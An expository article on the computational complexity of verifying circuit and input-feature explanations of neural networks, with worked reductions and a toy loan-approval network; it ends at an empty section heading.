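# How hard it is to check that a circuit or explanation is faithful to a neural network

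## What is being checked, and what does "hard" mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of numerical weights. These weights are set by training, so even the people who built a network often cannot say why it gives a particular output. Interpretability research tries to explain why. Some explanations identify a few features of the input as enough to determine the output. Others identify a small subnetwork, called a circuit, as responsible for the network's behaviour. Both kinds of explanation can be false, so anyone who plans to rely on one will want to check it. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can be used to study how much computation this takes. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to explanations by input features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of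 Computational Complexity*, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied it to circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

### What a claim about a circuit has to state

Suppose a supplier gives an auditor a network and claims that "these 40 units produce this behaviour." The auditor cannot test this claim without knowing on which inputs the 40 units should match the network and how close the match has to be. The auditor also needs to know what to set the other units' outputs to, because later units still take those outputs as input.

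A very small network shows how much hangs on the answers. Most of the theorems in this field concern multilayer perceptrons, which consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds them up, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed function to the sum. The usual function is ReLU, which turns a negative sum into 0 and leaves any other sum as it is. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Take a network that decides on loans from three yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0: income, savings and a guarantor. It has two inner units:

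- A = ReLU(income + savings − 1)
- B = ReLU(income + guarantor − 1)

Unit A has activation 1 when the applicant has both income and savings, and 0 otherwise. Unit B does the same for income and a guarantor. (Barceló and colleagues build an AND gate from a ReLU unit this way.) The output unit computes the score A + B − 1 and approves the loan if the score is 0 or more. The network therefore approves anyone who has an income and at least one of the other two.

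Suppose the supplier claims that unit A, together with the output unit, is the circuit behind the network's decisions. To test this, the auditor must replace B's activation with some number. Using 0 is called zero ablation, and using another value, such as B's average or a value recorded on another input, is called patching.

| Applicant | A | B | Full network | Circuit, B set to 0 | Circuit, B set to 1 |
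|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income (four cases) | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Income only | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Income and guarantor | 0 | 1 | approve | refuse | approve |
| Income and savings | 1 | 0 | approve | approve | approve |
| All three | 1 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |

Under zero ablation, the circuit agrees with the network on seven of the eight possible applicants. With B patched to 1, a value it takes for some applicants, the circuit agrees on only three. If the claim covers only applicants without a guarantor, it is true under zero ablation, because the circuit agrees with the network on all of them. The tolerance also matters. Under zero ablation, the circuit's score differs from the network's by 0 or 1. If a difference of 1 is acceptable, the circuit passes on every applicant, including the one it wrongly refuses. It fails on two applicants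 if the scores must be identical, even though one of them gets the right decision.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, put all three choices into one definition. Write f_G for the full network and f_C for the circuit, with the activations of everything outside the circuit fixed at a list of values α. The circuit is faithful on a domain Z, within tolerance δ, if

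‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z.

The bars stand for a measure of distance between two outputs. Z may be a finite set, like the eight applicants, or a continuous region, such as all images within a small distance of a photograph. Changing Z, α or δ changes the claim about the 40 units and may change whether it is true.

All the usual choices of α are open to dispute. Zero is somewhat arbitrary and may be a value that a unit never takes in normal operation, in which case the ablated network runs under conditions it never met in training. Averages and recorded activations avoid some of this, but they still test only the values that someone picked. Hadad and colleagues therefore also define a stricter property, under which the circuit must keep its output on a list of reference inputs for every set of activations that the rest of the network can produce on Z. The circuit in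 the loan example lacks this property, because an applicant with no income gets the loan when B is set to 1. The forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* makes a related complaint that the scores researchers use for circuits sound reasonable in words but can give counterintuitive results when written as exact formulas.

The choice of Z also determines which kind of check the auditor has to do. A single-input check compares the circuit and the network on one input, a finite-sample check compares them on a list of inputs, and a whole-domain check compares them on everything in Z. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if the claim about it covers known inputs and global if it covers all possible inputs. They link the gap between the two to what other researchers have called interpretability illusions, in which a circuit looks faithful on a test set but behaves differently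 from the network on other inputs.

More than one circuit can be faithful in this sense. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two binary inputs and six components. The network combines the components' outputs by exclusive-or, an operation under which two equal signals cancel, and its final output equals the second input. One component that copies the second input is a faithful circuit by itself, and so is a pair of other components that reach the same value by way of the first input. If the supplier also claims that the circuit is the smallest possible, or that it contains nothing superfluous, that claim needs its own check.

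### What a claim about input features has to state

For an explanation by features, the corresponding notion is a sufficient subset, which Barceló and colleagues call a sufficient reason. This is a set of features of one input whose values fix the network's output whatever values the other features take. Each way of filling in the other features is a completion. Suppose the network approves an applicant who has income and savings but no guarantor. Income and savings together are a sufficient subset if the network approves the applicant with or without a guarantor, as it does here. Income alone is not sufficient, because the network refuses an applicant who has income but neither savings nor a guarantor. By definition, the domain is all completions and the tolerance is zero. Each additional feature left free doubles the number of completions.

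### Finding an explanation and checking one

Finding an explanation is a separate task from checking one, and it is trivial unless the explanation's size is limited. The whole network is a faithful circuit, and the complete input is a sufficient subset. The search problem therefore always includes a size bound. For example, it might ask whether there is a set of at most 40 units whose circuit agrees with the network on every input in the domain. If a supplier provides 40 particular units, the auditor doesn't have to search for a set but still has to check that the circuit agrees with the network on every one of those inputs.

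How much work the supplier saves the auditor depends on the claim. If the claim concerns a single input, the auditor runs the network and the circuit once each and compares the results, however long the supplier searched for the circuit. If it concerns every input, the auditor no longer has to find a circuit but still has to verify that the supplied one matches the network on all inputs.

### The classes

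Complexity theory classifies decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions of the same form. "Do these two networks agree on this input?" is a decision problem, and each particular pair of networks with an input is an instance of it. The theory measures how the number of steps a method needs grows with the size n of the instance. The standard convention, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is to count the steps on the instance of each size that takes the method longest.

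**P** is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. The single-input check is in P.

**NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is extra information of length polynomial in n that lets someone confirm the answer in polynomial time. Deciding whether the circuit and network disagree on some applicant is an NP problem, and any applicant on whom they disagree is a certificate. The textbook example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables.

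**coNP** is the class of questions for which every "no" answer has such a certificate. "Do circuit and network agree on all applicants?" is in coNP, since a single applicant on which they disagree proves the answer is "no". The standard example is validity, the problem of deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy nests one kind of question inside the other. **Σ2p** contains questions of the form "there is a y such that for all z ...", such as whether there are 40 units that match the network on every input. **Π2p** contains questions in the reverse order, such as "For every combination of income and savings, is there a guarantor status that gets the loan approved?" The answer to that question is no, because of the applicants without income.

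**#P** is the class of counting problems that correspond to NP problems, such as counting how many completions of a partly filled form lead to approval. With income fixed at yes and the other two features free, three of the four completions do. **PP** is a related class of yes-or-no problems, which amount to deciding whether more than half do. Counting the completions that lead to approval is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count also answers that question. Barceló and colleagues report that #P is widely believed to be harder even than Σ2p.

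### What a hardness proof proves

Theorists show that a new problem B is hard by reducing a problem A of known difficulty to it, which means giving a fast procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A. The reduction must go from A to B, and this direction is easy to get wrong. B is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

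In the *Appendix* (2025) to their paper, Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small circuit is hard even for a single input. They start from CLIQUE, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph of points and lines contains k points with a line between every two of them. From the graph they build a network with an input unit, a unit for each point, a unit for each line and an output unit. A line's unit switches on only when the units for both of its endpoints are on. For k = 3, the output unit switches on only when at least three line units are on. If the graph has at least three lines, the full network's output is on, and the problem is to decide whether some circuit of at most eight units keeps it on when zero ablation removes the rest. Such a circuit needs the input unit, the output unit and at least three line units, which leaves room for at most three point units. Three lines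 among three points make a triangle, so the circuit exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. The same construction works for every k. A fast general method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques quickly and, because CLIQUE is NP-complete, give a fast method for every problem in NP.

The results on checking use the same style of proof. Barceló and colleagues show that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, with a size that grows only polynomially with the formula, so whatever is hard to decide about formulas is also hard to decide about networks. For multilayer perceptrons, they find that checking whether a given subset is sufficient is coNP-complete, while deciding whether a small sufficient subset exists is Σ2p-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

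A hardness result is weaker than the word "hard" suggests. It concerns the worst instances, and some instances of a hard problem are very easy. It also concerns how the computation required grows with the size of the input, so one particular network with one particular circuit is a single instance and has no complexity class. Dawar (2012), in the Cambridge lecture notes *Complexity Theory*, lists questions to ask about an NP-complete problem, including whether there is only one instance to solve, at what size the problem becomes difficult, and whether the inputs obey restrictions that a special-purpose method could use. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that too little is known about which instances arise in interpretability, so it makes sense to ask first what is solvable without further assumptions. Whether trained networks resemble the worst cases is a separate,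 empirical question.

Hardness is also conditional, because nobody has proved that P differs from NP. If the two were equal, every problem in NP, in coNP and on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would have a polynomial-time method. Nearly all theorists expect that they differ. Here, "no fast general method exists" is short for "none exists unless P = NP".

### One counterexample against every input

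Establishing a claim about a whole domain takes much more than refuting it. The applicant with an income, a guarantor and no savings is enough to refute the claim that unit A explains the loan decisions. Anyone can run the network and the circuit once each on that applicant and see that they disagree, without having to trust whoever found the example. Software for verifying networks uses the same logic. Hadad and colleagues state the verification problem so that the answer is "No" if even one input meets the input condition and produces an unsafe output.

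The obvious way to confirm a true claim is to check every input in the domain. This takes eight runs with three binary features, but with 60 it takes 2⁶⁰, which is more than the age of the universe in seconds (a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A continuous domain has infinitely many inputs. There may be a faster method than enumeration, and some problems have short certificates both for true claims and for false ones. For example, one can show that a number has a divisor below some bound by naming the divisor, and that it has none by giving the number's complete prime factorisation, which anyone can check quickly. For coNP-complete problems, no short certificate is known for true claims. Dawar (2016), in *Complexity Theory*, a later version of the Cambridge notes, states that if validity had such certificates, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists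 do not believe.

Assuming NP ≠ coNP is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. P and NP could differ while NP and coNP coincide, and then every true whole-domain claim of this kind would have a short proof, though the supplier might need exponential time to find it. A false claim has a short refutation in the form of a counterexample, but finding one means solving an NP problem, so an auditor who isn't given a counterexample may search for a long time without success.

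If NP and coNP differ, no system of proofs can be quick to check and also give every true claim a short proof. Many individual claims still have short proofs. For example, we can prove that the loan network refuses everyone without an income without trying the four cases. When income is 0, neither sum inside A and B can exceed 0, so both activations are 0 and the score is −1. The argument would be no longer with a thousand kinds of guarantor, as long as each had its own unit built like B.

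## How hard is it to check that input features settle the output?

In the problem that Barceló and colleagues call CheckSufficientReason, an instance consists of a model, an input and a subset of the input's features. The answer is "yes" if the subset is sufficient. All features and outputs are yes-or-no, as in the loan example.

Trying every completion quickly becomes impossible as the number of free features grows. With 30 free binary features there are about 1.07 billion completions, and a computer that does a million runs per second can try them all in about 18 minutes. With 100 there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years even at a billion runs per second.

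Barceló and colleagues prove that checking whether given input features settle the output takes only linear time for perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams, two simple kinds of model. For multilayer perceptrons, the check is coNP-complete.

### Two models that are easy to check

A perceptron is a network without inner units. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its features, plus a bias, is 0 or more. Suppose a lender approves every applicant for whom this score is at least 0:

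3 × income + 2 × savings + 1 × guarantor − 2 × debts − 3

An applicant with an income and savings but no guarantor and no debts scores 2 and gets the loan. To check whether income and savings settle the decision, the auditor gives each free feature the value that is worst for the applicant. That value is 0 for the guarantor, which has a positive weight, and 1 for debts, which have a negative weight. The score is then 3 + 2 + 0 − 2 − 3 = 0, which is still an approval. No other completion scores lower, so income and savings are a sufficient subset. Income alone is not sufficient, because its worst completion scores 3 − 2 − 3 = −2.

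A single run is enough because each feature adds its own amount to the score, whatever values the other features take, so its worst value is the same in every completion. In a network with inner units, a feature's worst value can depend on the other features. For example, if a network approves when exactly one of two features is 1, the worst value of each depends on the other. In some networks with inner units, though, the worst values are still fixed. In the loan network with units A and B, every weight is positive, so a 0 never helps an applicant, and the auditor can test any claim about an approval by setting all free features to 0.

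A decision tree asks about one feature at a time and follows the branch for the answer until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A free binary decision diagram works the same way, except that branches may rejoin. "Free" means that no path asks about the same feature twice. The loan network's decisions fit into a small tree:

- Without an income, refuse.
- With an income and savings, approve.
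- With an income but no savings, approve if there is a guarantor and refuse if there is none.

To check whether income alone settles an approval, the auditor deletes the "no income" branch and looks at the leaves that can still be reached from the first question. One of them is a refusal, so the claim fails. If the subset also includes savings, the auditor deletes the "no savings" branch too, and only an approval is left. This method depends on the ban on repeated questions. If a path could require an income at one point and no income at another, the auditor could mistake a leaf that no applicant ever reaches for a counterexample.

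The tree and the loan network make identical decisions, so the difficulty of a check depends on how the function is represented. Unless P = NP, networks can't in general be converted into decision diagrams in polynomial time, because the conversion followed by the quick check on the diagram would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time.

### Turning a formula into a network

For multilayer perceptrons, membership in coNP is the easy half of the proof, since any completion that changes the output is a certificate for "no". For hardness, Barceló and colleagues reduce validity to CheckSufficientReason. They translate a given formula into a network gate by gate, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

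- **NOT** is ReLU(−x + 1), a unit with one weight of −1 and a bias of 1.
- **AND** of n inputs is ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), a unit with n weights of 1 and a bias of −(n − 1). Units A and B in the loan network are AND gates of this kind with n = 2.
- **OR** needs no unit of its own, because "p or q" means the same as "not (not p and not q)".

Every gate outputs 0 or 1, so its output can serve as the input of another gate. In a multilayer perceptron, each layer takes input only from the layer before it. If a gate uses a value from further back, a ReLU(x) unit in each layer in between carries it forward unchanged. The last unit outputs 1 if 2x − 1 is at least 0, which turns the final 0 or 1 into the network's decision. The translation takes polynomial time.

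Take the formula "(p and q) or (not p and r) or (not r)". It is false only if all three parts are false, which gives this network:

- U₁ = ReLU(1 − p), for "not p"
- U₂ = ReLU(p + q − 1), for "p and q"
- U₃ = ReLU(U₁ + r − 1), for "not p and r"
- U₄ = ReLU(1 − U₂) and U₅ = ReLU(1 − U₃), for the negations of those two parts
- U₆ = ReLU(U₄ + U₅ + r − 2), which is 1 only if all three parts are false
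- Output = ReLU(1 − U₆)

The variable r goes into U₆ directly because the part "not r" is false exactly when r is 1.

| p | q | r | U₂ | U₃ | U₆ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

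Now take the input with p, q and r all 0, which has output 1. The empty subset fixes nothing, so all eight rows are completions. The empty subset is therefore sufficient for this input only if the output is 1 in every row, meaning that the formula is valid. It is not sufficient here, because the counterexample p = 1, q = 0, r = 1 has output 0. If the formula had a fourth part, "or (p and not q)", that row would also have output 1, the formula would be valid and the empty subset would be sufficient.

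We can test any formula for validity the same way, by building its network and running it on the all-zeros input. If the output is 0, the formula is false under that assignment, so it is not valid. If the output is 1, the formula is valid exactly when the empty subset is sufficient. A fast method for CheckSufficientReason would therefore give a fast method for deciding validity and every other problem in coNP.

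An empty subset is an odd explanation, since it means that the network always gives the same output. But checking is just as hard for subsets that aren't empty. We can add a feature s to the network and make the output 1 exactly when s is 1 and the formula is true. For an input with s = 1 and output 1, the explanation "s settles the output" is then correct exactly when the formula is valid. We can make the subset as large as we like by adding features that the network ignores. The difficulty comes from the free features. If there are only 20 of them, about a million runs are enough to check the claim, even for a very large network.

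Limiting the network's depth does not remove the difficulty either. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for multilayer perceptrons already hold for a small, fixed number of layers. The example suggests why. Its number of layers is enough for any formula that uses "or" to join parts made of variables and negated variables linked by "and", because more variables and parts only make the layers wider. Checking validity is coNP-complete even for formulas of this shape.

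### Checking a subset and finding the smallest

Barceló and colleagues also classify the search problem, which asks whether an input has a sufficient subset of at most k features.

| Model | Is this subset sufficient? | Is there a sufficient subset of at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | P | P |
| Free binary decision diagram | P | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ2p-complete |

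For a perceptron, the supplier can rank the features by how far the score might fall if each were left free, and then test whether the top k are sufficient. In the lender's formula, freeing income could lower the score by 3 points, and freeing either savings or the absence of debts could lower it by 2. Freeing the missing guarantor would not lower it. No single feature is sufficient, but income together with either savings or the absence of debts is.

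An auditor gains most from having a supplier when the model is a decision diagram, or even a plain decision tree, because the supplier's search is NP-complete while the auditor's check takes linear time. With a multilayer perceptron, both tasks are hard.

To prove the Σ2p result, Barceló and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether at most k of the conditions in the last part of a formula, which has the same "or of ands" shape, are enough to make the whole formula true. Translating this problem directly into a network fails because a small sufficient subset might use features that the last part does not mention. They therefore replace each of those features with k + 1 copies and build k + 1 versions of the formula, each with its own copies, and require every version to be true. A subset of k features leaves at least one version with none of its copies fixed, so fixing copies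 doesn't help make every version true.

Finding even an approximately smallest subset of features that settles the output is hard. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* that, for n features, it is Σ2p-hard to get within a factor of just under √n of the smallest size.

An auditor should therefore distinguish the claim that a subset is the smallest from the claim that it contains nothing superfluous. Suppose the auditor has already established that a supplier's 10 features out of 100 are sufficient. To show that none is superfluous, the supplier can provide, for each of the ten, an input that matches the original on the other nine but gives a different output. The auditor can confirm these with ten runs. There is no need to test removing several features at once, because an input that matches the original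 on nine features also matches it on any subset of those nine. Showing that no smaller subset is sufficient is much harder, since a direct check has to rule out about 1.9 trillion subsets of nine features.

### Continuous inputs

Bassan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of sufficient subset for features that can take any value in a range, such as the brightness of a pixel. A subset is baseline sufficient if the network's classification stays the same when the free features are set to one particular list of values, such as all-black pixels. Checking this takes one run. A subset is robust sufficient if the classification stays the same for all values of the free features within a distance ε of the original ones, and probabilistic sufficient if it stays the same with at least a stated probability. The robust kind is closest to CheckSufficientReason, and checking it is a problem that neural-network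 verification programs are designed to solve.

The robust check raises a difficulty that binary features do not. A counterexample might be a number with too many digits to write down in polynomial space. It is then no longer obvious that the problem is in coNP. Bassan and colleagues use a different certificate, following earlier work by Sälzer and Lange. For each ReLU unit, the certificate records whether the unit is on, and passes its sum along, or off, and outputs 0. Once this pattern is given, the network's outputs are linear functions of its inputs. The auditor then has to decide whether some input satisfies a set of linear conditions:

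- It has the original values on the supplier's subset.
- It lies within ε of the original values on the other features.
- It produces the recorded pattern.
- It gives some other class a higher score than the original class.

Linear programming, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities, solves this in polynomial time, so the check is still in coNP. But a network with m ReLU units has up to 2ᵐ patterns, so trying them all is no more practical than trying all completions of a hundred binary features.

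The hardness proof also needs repair, because the gates compute logic only on zeros and ones, and an input of 0.4 might give a counterexample that corresponds to no assignment. Bassan and colleagues deal with this by adding the following expression for each feature:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The expression's absolute value is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so it equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Suppose a network adds this distance for every feature to the formula's output and approves whenever the total is above 0. It then approves every input that has a feature other than 0 or 1, so the only possible counterexamples are assignments that make the formula false. Bassan and colleagues use the expression to prove that finding a smallest subset is Σ2p-complete for continuous inputs as well. Applying it to the empty subset also shows that checking a subset is coNP-hard.

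### Explanations given as if-then rules

A supplier may also describe a network by rules, such as "if the applicant has an income and savings, the network approves". Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule must hold for every x. A claim about a sufficient subset is a rule of this kind, where φ fixes the values of some features and leaves the rest open. Other rules use intervals ("income between 2,000 and 3,000"), linear comparisons ("debts at most a third of income") or counts ("at least two of these three conditions hold").

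Wurm proves that checking any of these rules is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. His proof takes a formula with q clauses, all of which have to be true, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. Deciding whether some assignment makes such a formula true is NP-complete. The network has one feature x between 0 and 1 for each variable and computes the output as follows:

1. It turns each feature into two numbers, 2x − 1 to stand for the variable and 1 − 2x to stand for its negation. It replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. At least one of the two numbers is therefore always 0.
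2. For each clause, it adds up the three numbers that belong to the clause and cuts off the sum at 1.
3. It outputs ReLU(sum over all clauses − (q − 1)).

If an assignment makes every clause true, the output for that assignment is 1. If no assignment does, the output is 0 for every input, including fractional ones. This is because rounding each feature to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false, and the three numbers in that clause were already 0 before the rounding. The other q − 1 clauses contribute at most 1 each, so the last step gives 0. The rule "if all features lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

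In this construction, the output is either 0 everywhere or 1 somewhere, so checking that it is below 0.1 is just as hard as checking that it is below 1. An auditor who accepts a less exact claim may therefore face the same worst-case difficulty.

Wurm's proof for Boolean networks, whose units output only 0 or 1 and whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, does not depend on what the network computes. The rule's condition is an arbitrary formula, and its conclusion is one that no output can meet. The rule then holds only if no input satisfies the formula, which is hard to check. An auditor could avoid this problem by accepting only rules with simple conditions. That would not remove the difficulty in the ReLU proof, which comes from the network, since the condition there is only that every feature lies between 0 and 1.

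Some claims compare two inputs, such as "more savings never turn an approval into a refusal", which Wurm calls a monotonicity rule. He reduces checking such a rule to checking an ordinary one by putting two copies of the network side by side, one for each input. The claim that a network ignores an applicant's postcode also compares two inputs, which differ only in the postcode. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call the remaining features a global sufficient reason if their values settle the output for every input. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that agree on these features but get different outputs. This is a strict requirement, because a global sufficient reason has to include every feature that ever affects the output, and in practice that may be all of them.

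An auditor can also check whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that the rules do not contradict each other, and exhaustive, meaning that they determine an output for every input. For the loan network, the rules "income and savings lead to approval" and "no income leads to refusal" are both true, but they are not exhaustive because they don't cover applicants with an income and no savings. Wurm shows that deciding consistency or exhaustiveness is coNP-hard once rules may combine linear conditions. Neither check involves running the network. If two rules give different outputs for the same input, the auditor knows that at least one is false before testing either.

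For about thirty years, researchers have been writing programs that extract rules from neural networks. Wurm points out that many of these programs rely on randomness and over-approximation, and he knew of no earlier work on verifying the rules they produce. The tool described in *Prophecy* (2025) infers rules from neuron activations and validates them statistically, and it has a separate option for selecting rules to prove. An auditor who receives rules from such a tool has to ask which ones have only been validated statistically.

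### When the free features come from a list

All these hardness results assume that the free features can take any value in their range. An auditor could instead take the values from a list of inputs, such as 10,000 past loan applications. The auditor could check whether the network gives the same output for every listed applicant who matches the explained applicant on the supplier's subset. Or the auditor could keep the explained applicant's values on the subset, copy the other values from each listed applicant in turn, and check whether the output changes. Either method needs at most 10,000 further runs, whether 30 features are free or 100.

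The check takes little computation because the claim now covers much less. Suppose every past applicant with an income also had savings or a guarantor. Matching whole applicants would then make income look sufficient for approval, although the loan network rejects anyone with only an income. If the subset contains many features, there may be no matching applicant on the list, so the claim passes untested. Copying values always gives 10,000 tests, but it mixes two people's data and can produce combinations that never occur. Bassan, Eliav and Gur warn that such unfamiliar inputs can lead to wrong judgements about whether a subset is sufficient.

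A less obvious drawback of copying values is that adding features to a sufficient subset can make it insufficient. Suppose an applicant to the loan network has an income and savings but no guarantor, and the list has one entry, a person with only a guarantor. If the subset is income alone, the mixed applicant has an income and a guarantor and gets the loan, so the subset passes. If the subset is income and the absence of a guarantor, the mixed applicant has only an income and is refused, so the subset fails. This cannot happen when the free features can take all values, because fixing another feature only removes completions.

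Finding a small subset can be hard even when checking one is trivial. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find a subset for a single input whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest. This holds for neural networks even if the list has only one entry, in which case the check takes one run. They also show that the search is easier for claims about the average agreement over all inputs on the list. Fixing another feature never lowers this average, so a supplier can start with all features and remove them one at a time, as long as the average stays high enough. This takes polynomial time and ends with a subset from which no feature can be removed without the average falling too low.

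## How hard is it to check that a circuit is faithful?

Checking a circuit on a list of inputs also takes little compute. For a network with a million weights and a list of 10,000 inputs, running both the network and the circuit on the whole list takes about 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Finding a small circuit is NP-hard even for a single input, as the reduction from CLIQUE showed. The search problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because the auditor can quickly check a proposed circuit.

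For some other claims about units, even finding the units is easy. A supplier may say that certain units respond to a concept, such as "the image contains a dog". Adolfi and colleagues call these gnostic neurons and define them by two lists of inputs and a threshold. A gnostic neuron's activation reaches the threshold on every input in the first list and stays below it on every input in the second. The definition doesn't cover inputs outside the lists. Anyone can find all such units by running the network on both lists and testing each unit separately.

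### Finding a circuit that works on every input

If the circuit has to match the network on every input, it no longer works as a certificate, because confirming the match may take exponentially many runs. The search problem then has the form "there is a circuit such that for all inputs the outputs agree", which places it in Σ2p. Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is Σ2p-complete for multilayer perceptrons with binary inputs.

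Their reduction starts from a problem about valid formulas of the "or of ands" shape. The question is whether k of the formula's parts are enough to make a valid formula by themselves. Take this formula, which is true under every assignment:

(p and q) or (p and not q) or (not p) or q

Three parts are enough here. The part "p and q" is superfluous because "q" covers every case in which it is true. No two parts are enough. (The proof uses parts with three variables each, but shorter ones show the idea.)

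The network for such a formula contains:

- an input unit for each variable
- two units for each variable, one that is on when the variable is 1 and one that is on when it is 0
- a unit for each part, which is on when the part is true
- a guard unit, which is on only if the number of variable units that are on is at least the number of variables
- a second unit for each part, which is on only if the part's first unit and the guard are both on
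- an output unit, which is on if any of these second units is on

For any input, exactly one of the two units for each variable is on, so the guard is always on in the full network. Since the formula is valid, the output is always 1. If a circuit leaves out a variable unit, some input turns the guard off and the output becomes 0. A faithful circuit must therefore keep all the variable units. It can be smaller than the full network only by dropping parts of the formula, and each dropped part removes two units.

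The example has 2 variables and 4 parts, so it has 16 units. Leaving out "p and q" gives a faithful circuit of 14 units, the smallest possible. In general, for a formula with v variables, a faithful circuit of at most 3v + 2k + 2 units exists exactly when k of its parts make a valid formula. A fast method for finding small faithful circuits would therefore also solve the formula problem quickly, and that problem is Σ2p-complete.

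### Checking a supplied circuit on every input

The same construction shows that checking is hard. Take any formula of this shape and add two parts, "p" and "not p". The longer formula is always valid, so its network always outputs 1. Suppose the supplier offers the circuit that leaves out the units for the two added parts. That circuit is faithful exactly when the original formula is valid, and deciding that is coNP-complete. This result follows from Adolfi and colleagues' construction but is not one of their theorems, because they classify finding a circuit and do not treat checking a supplied one as a separate problem.

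We can get the same result by leaving out a single unit. The ReLU network built earlier for "(p and q) or (not p and r) or (not r)" has a unit U₆ that is 1 when the formula is false and 0 when it is true. Add a unit u with a bias of 1 and incoming weights of 0, so that its activation is always 1. Then change the end of the network to:

- V = ReLU(U₆ − u)
- Output = ReLU(1 − V)

Since u is 1 and U₆ is at most 1, V is always 0 and the full network always outputs 1. The supplier offers the circuit that contains everything except u. Zero-ablating u makes V equal U₆, so the circuit outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The circuit disagrees with the network on p = 1, q = 0, r = 1 and agrees on the other seven inputs. If the formula were valid, the circuit would agree with the network on all eight.

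This works for any formula, so a fast method for checking circuits would also decide validity quickly. The check is also in coNP, so it is coNP-complete under zero ablation.

The check is hard even for a circuit that contains nearly the whole network, because the circuit here lacks only one unit. It is also equally hard for every tolerance below 1, because the two outputs differ by either 0 or 1. As with input features, restricting the domain so that few inputs are free does help.

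The supplier's search is harder than the auditor's check. The auditor can write the question of whether the outputs differ on any input as a single SAT problem and give it to a SAT solver, a program that handles many large formulas in practice even though SAT is hard in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search for a small circuit can also be turned into a SAT problem if the circuit only has to work on one input. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the search can't be translated into a SAT problem in polynomial time unless NP and Σ2p are the same class.

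### Patching does not make the check easier

The always-on unit u depends on a weakness of zero ablation, which sets u to 0, a value u never takes. If the auditor instead patches u with its activation on a reference input, u stays at 1, as in the full network, and the circuit is trivially faithful.

Checking becomes hard again if we replace u with a unit W that is an exact copy of U₆, so that V = ReLU(U₆ − W). The two activations always cancel, so the full network again outputs 1 on every input. The circuit leaves out W. If the auditor records W on the reference input p = q = r = 0, where the formula is true, the recorded value is 0. With W fixed at 0, the circuit outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true, so it is faithful exactly when the formula is valid.

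This time the patched value is one that W takes in normal operation. A reference input that produces this value is easy to find for a formula of this shape, since it only has to make one part of the formula true. Averaging over a list of reference inputs doesn't remove the difficulty, because W may be 0 on every input in the list.

Hadad and colleagues define a stricter property, patching robustness, which covers every set of activations that the omitted units can produce on the domain. It is also hard to check, even for one reference input. Suppose the network's output is ReLU(1 − W), the circuit omits W, and the reference input is p = q = r = 0, where the network outputs 1. If W takes its value from another input z, the circuit's output on the reference input is 1 when z makes the formula true and 0 when it doesn't. The property therefore holds exactly when every z makes the formula true.

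Researchers also patch in the other direction, copying activations into the units they are studying and letting the rest of the network run normally. This tests the claim that those units control the output. For example, in the loan network unit A has activation 1 for an applicant with an income and savings. If we copy this 1 into A while the network processes someone else, the score is 1 + B − 1, which is never below 0, so the network approves everybody. Copying A's activation of 0 from an applicant without savings does not force a refusal, since someone with an income and a guarantor still gets the loan.

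Adolfi and colleagues call this problem circuit patching and study the search for a small set of controlling units. Checking a given set on a list of inputs takes one patched run per input. Checking it on all possible inputs is coNP-complete. To show that this is hard, we can build a network that outputs 1 when a Boolean formula is true and an extra input s is 1, and 0 otherwise, with a single unit relaying s. If we patch in that unit's activation from an input where the network outputs 1, the patched network outputs 1 on every input exactly when the formula is valid.

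### Removing any few units

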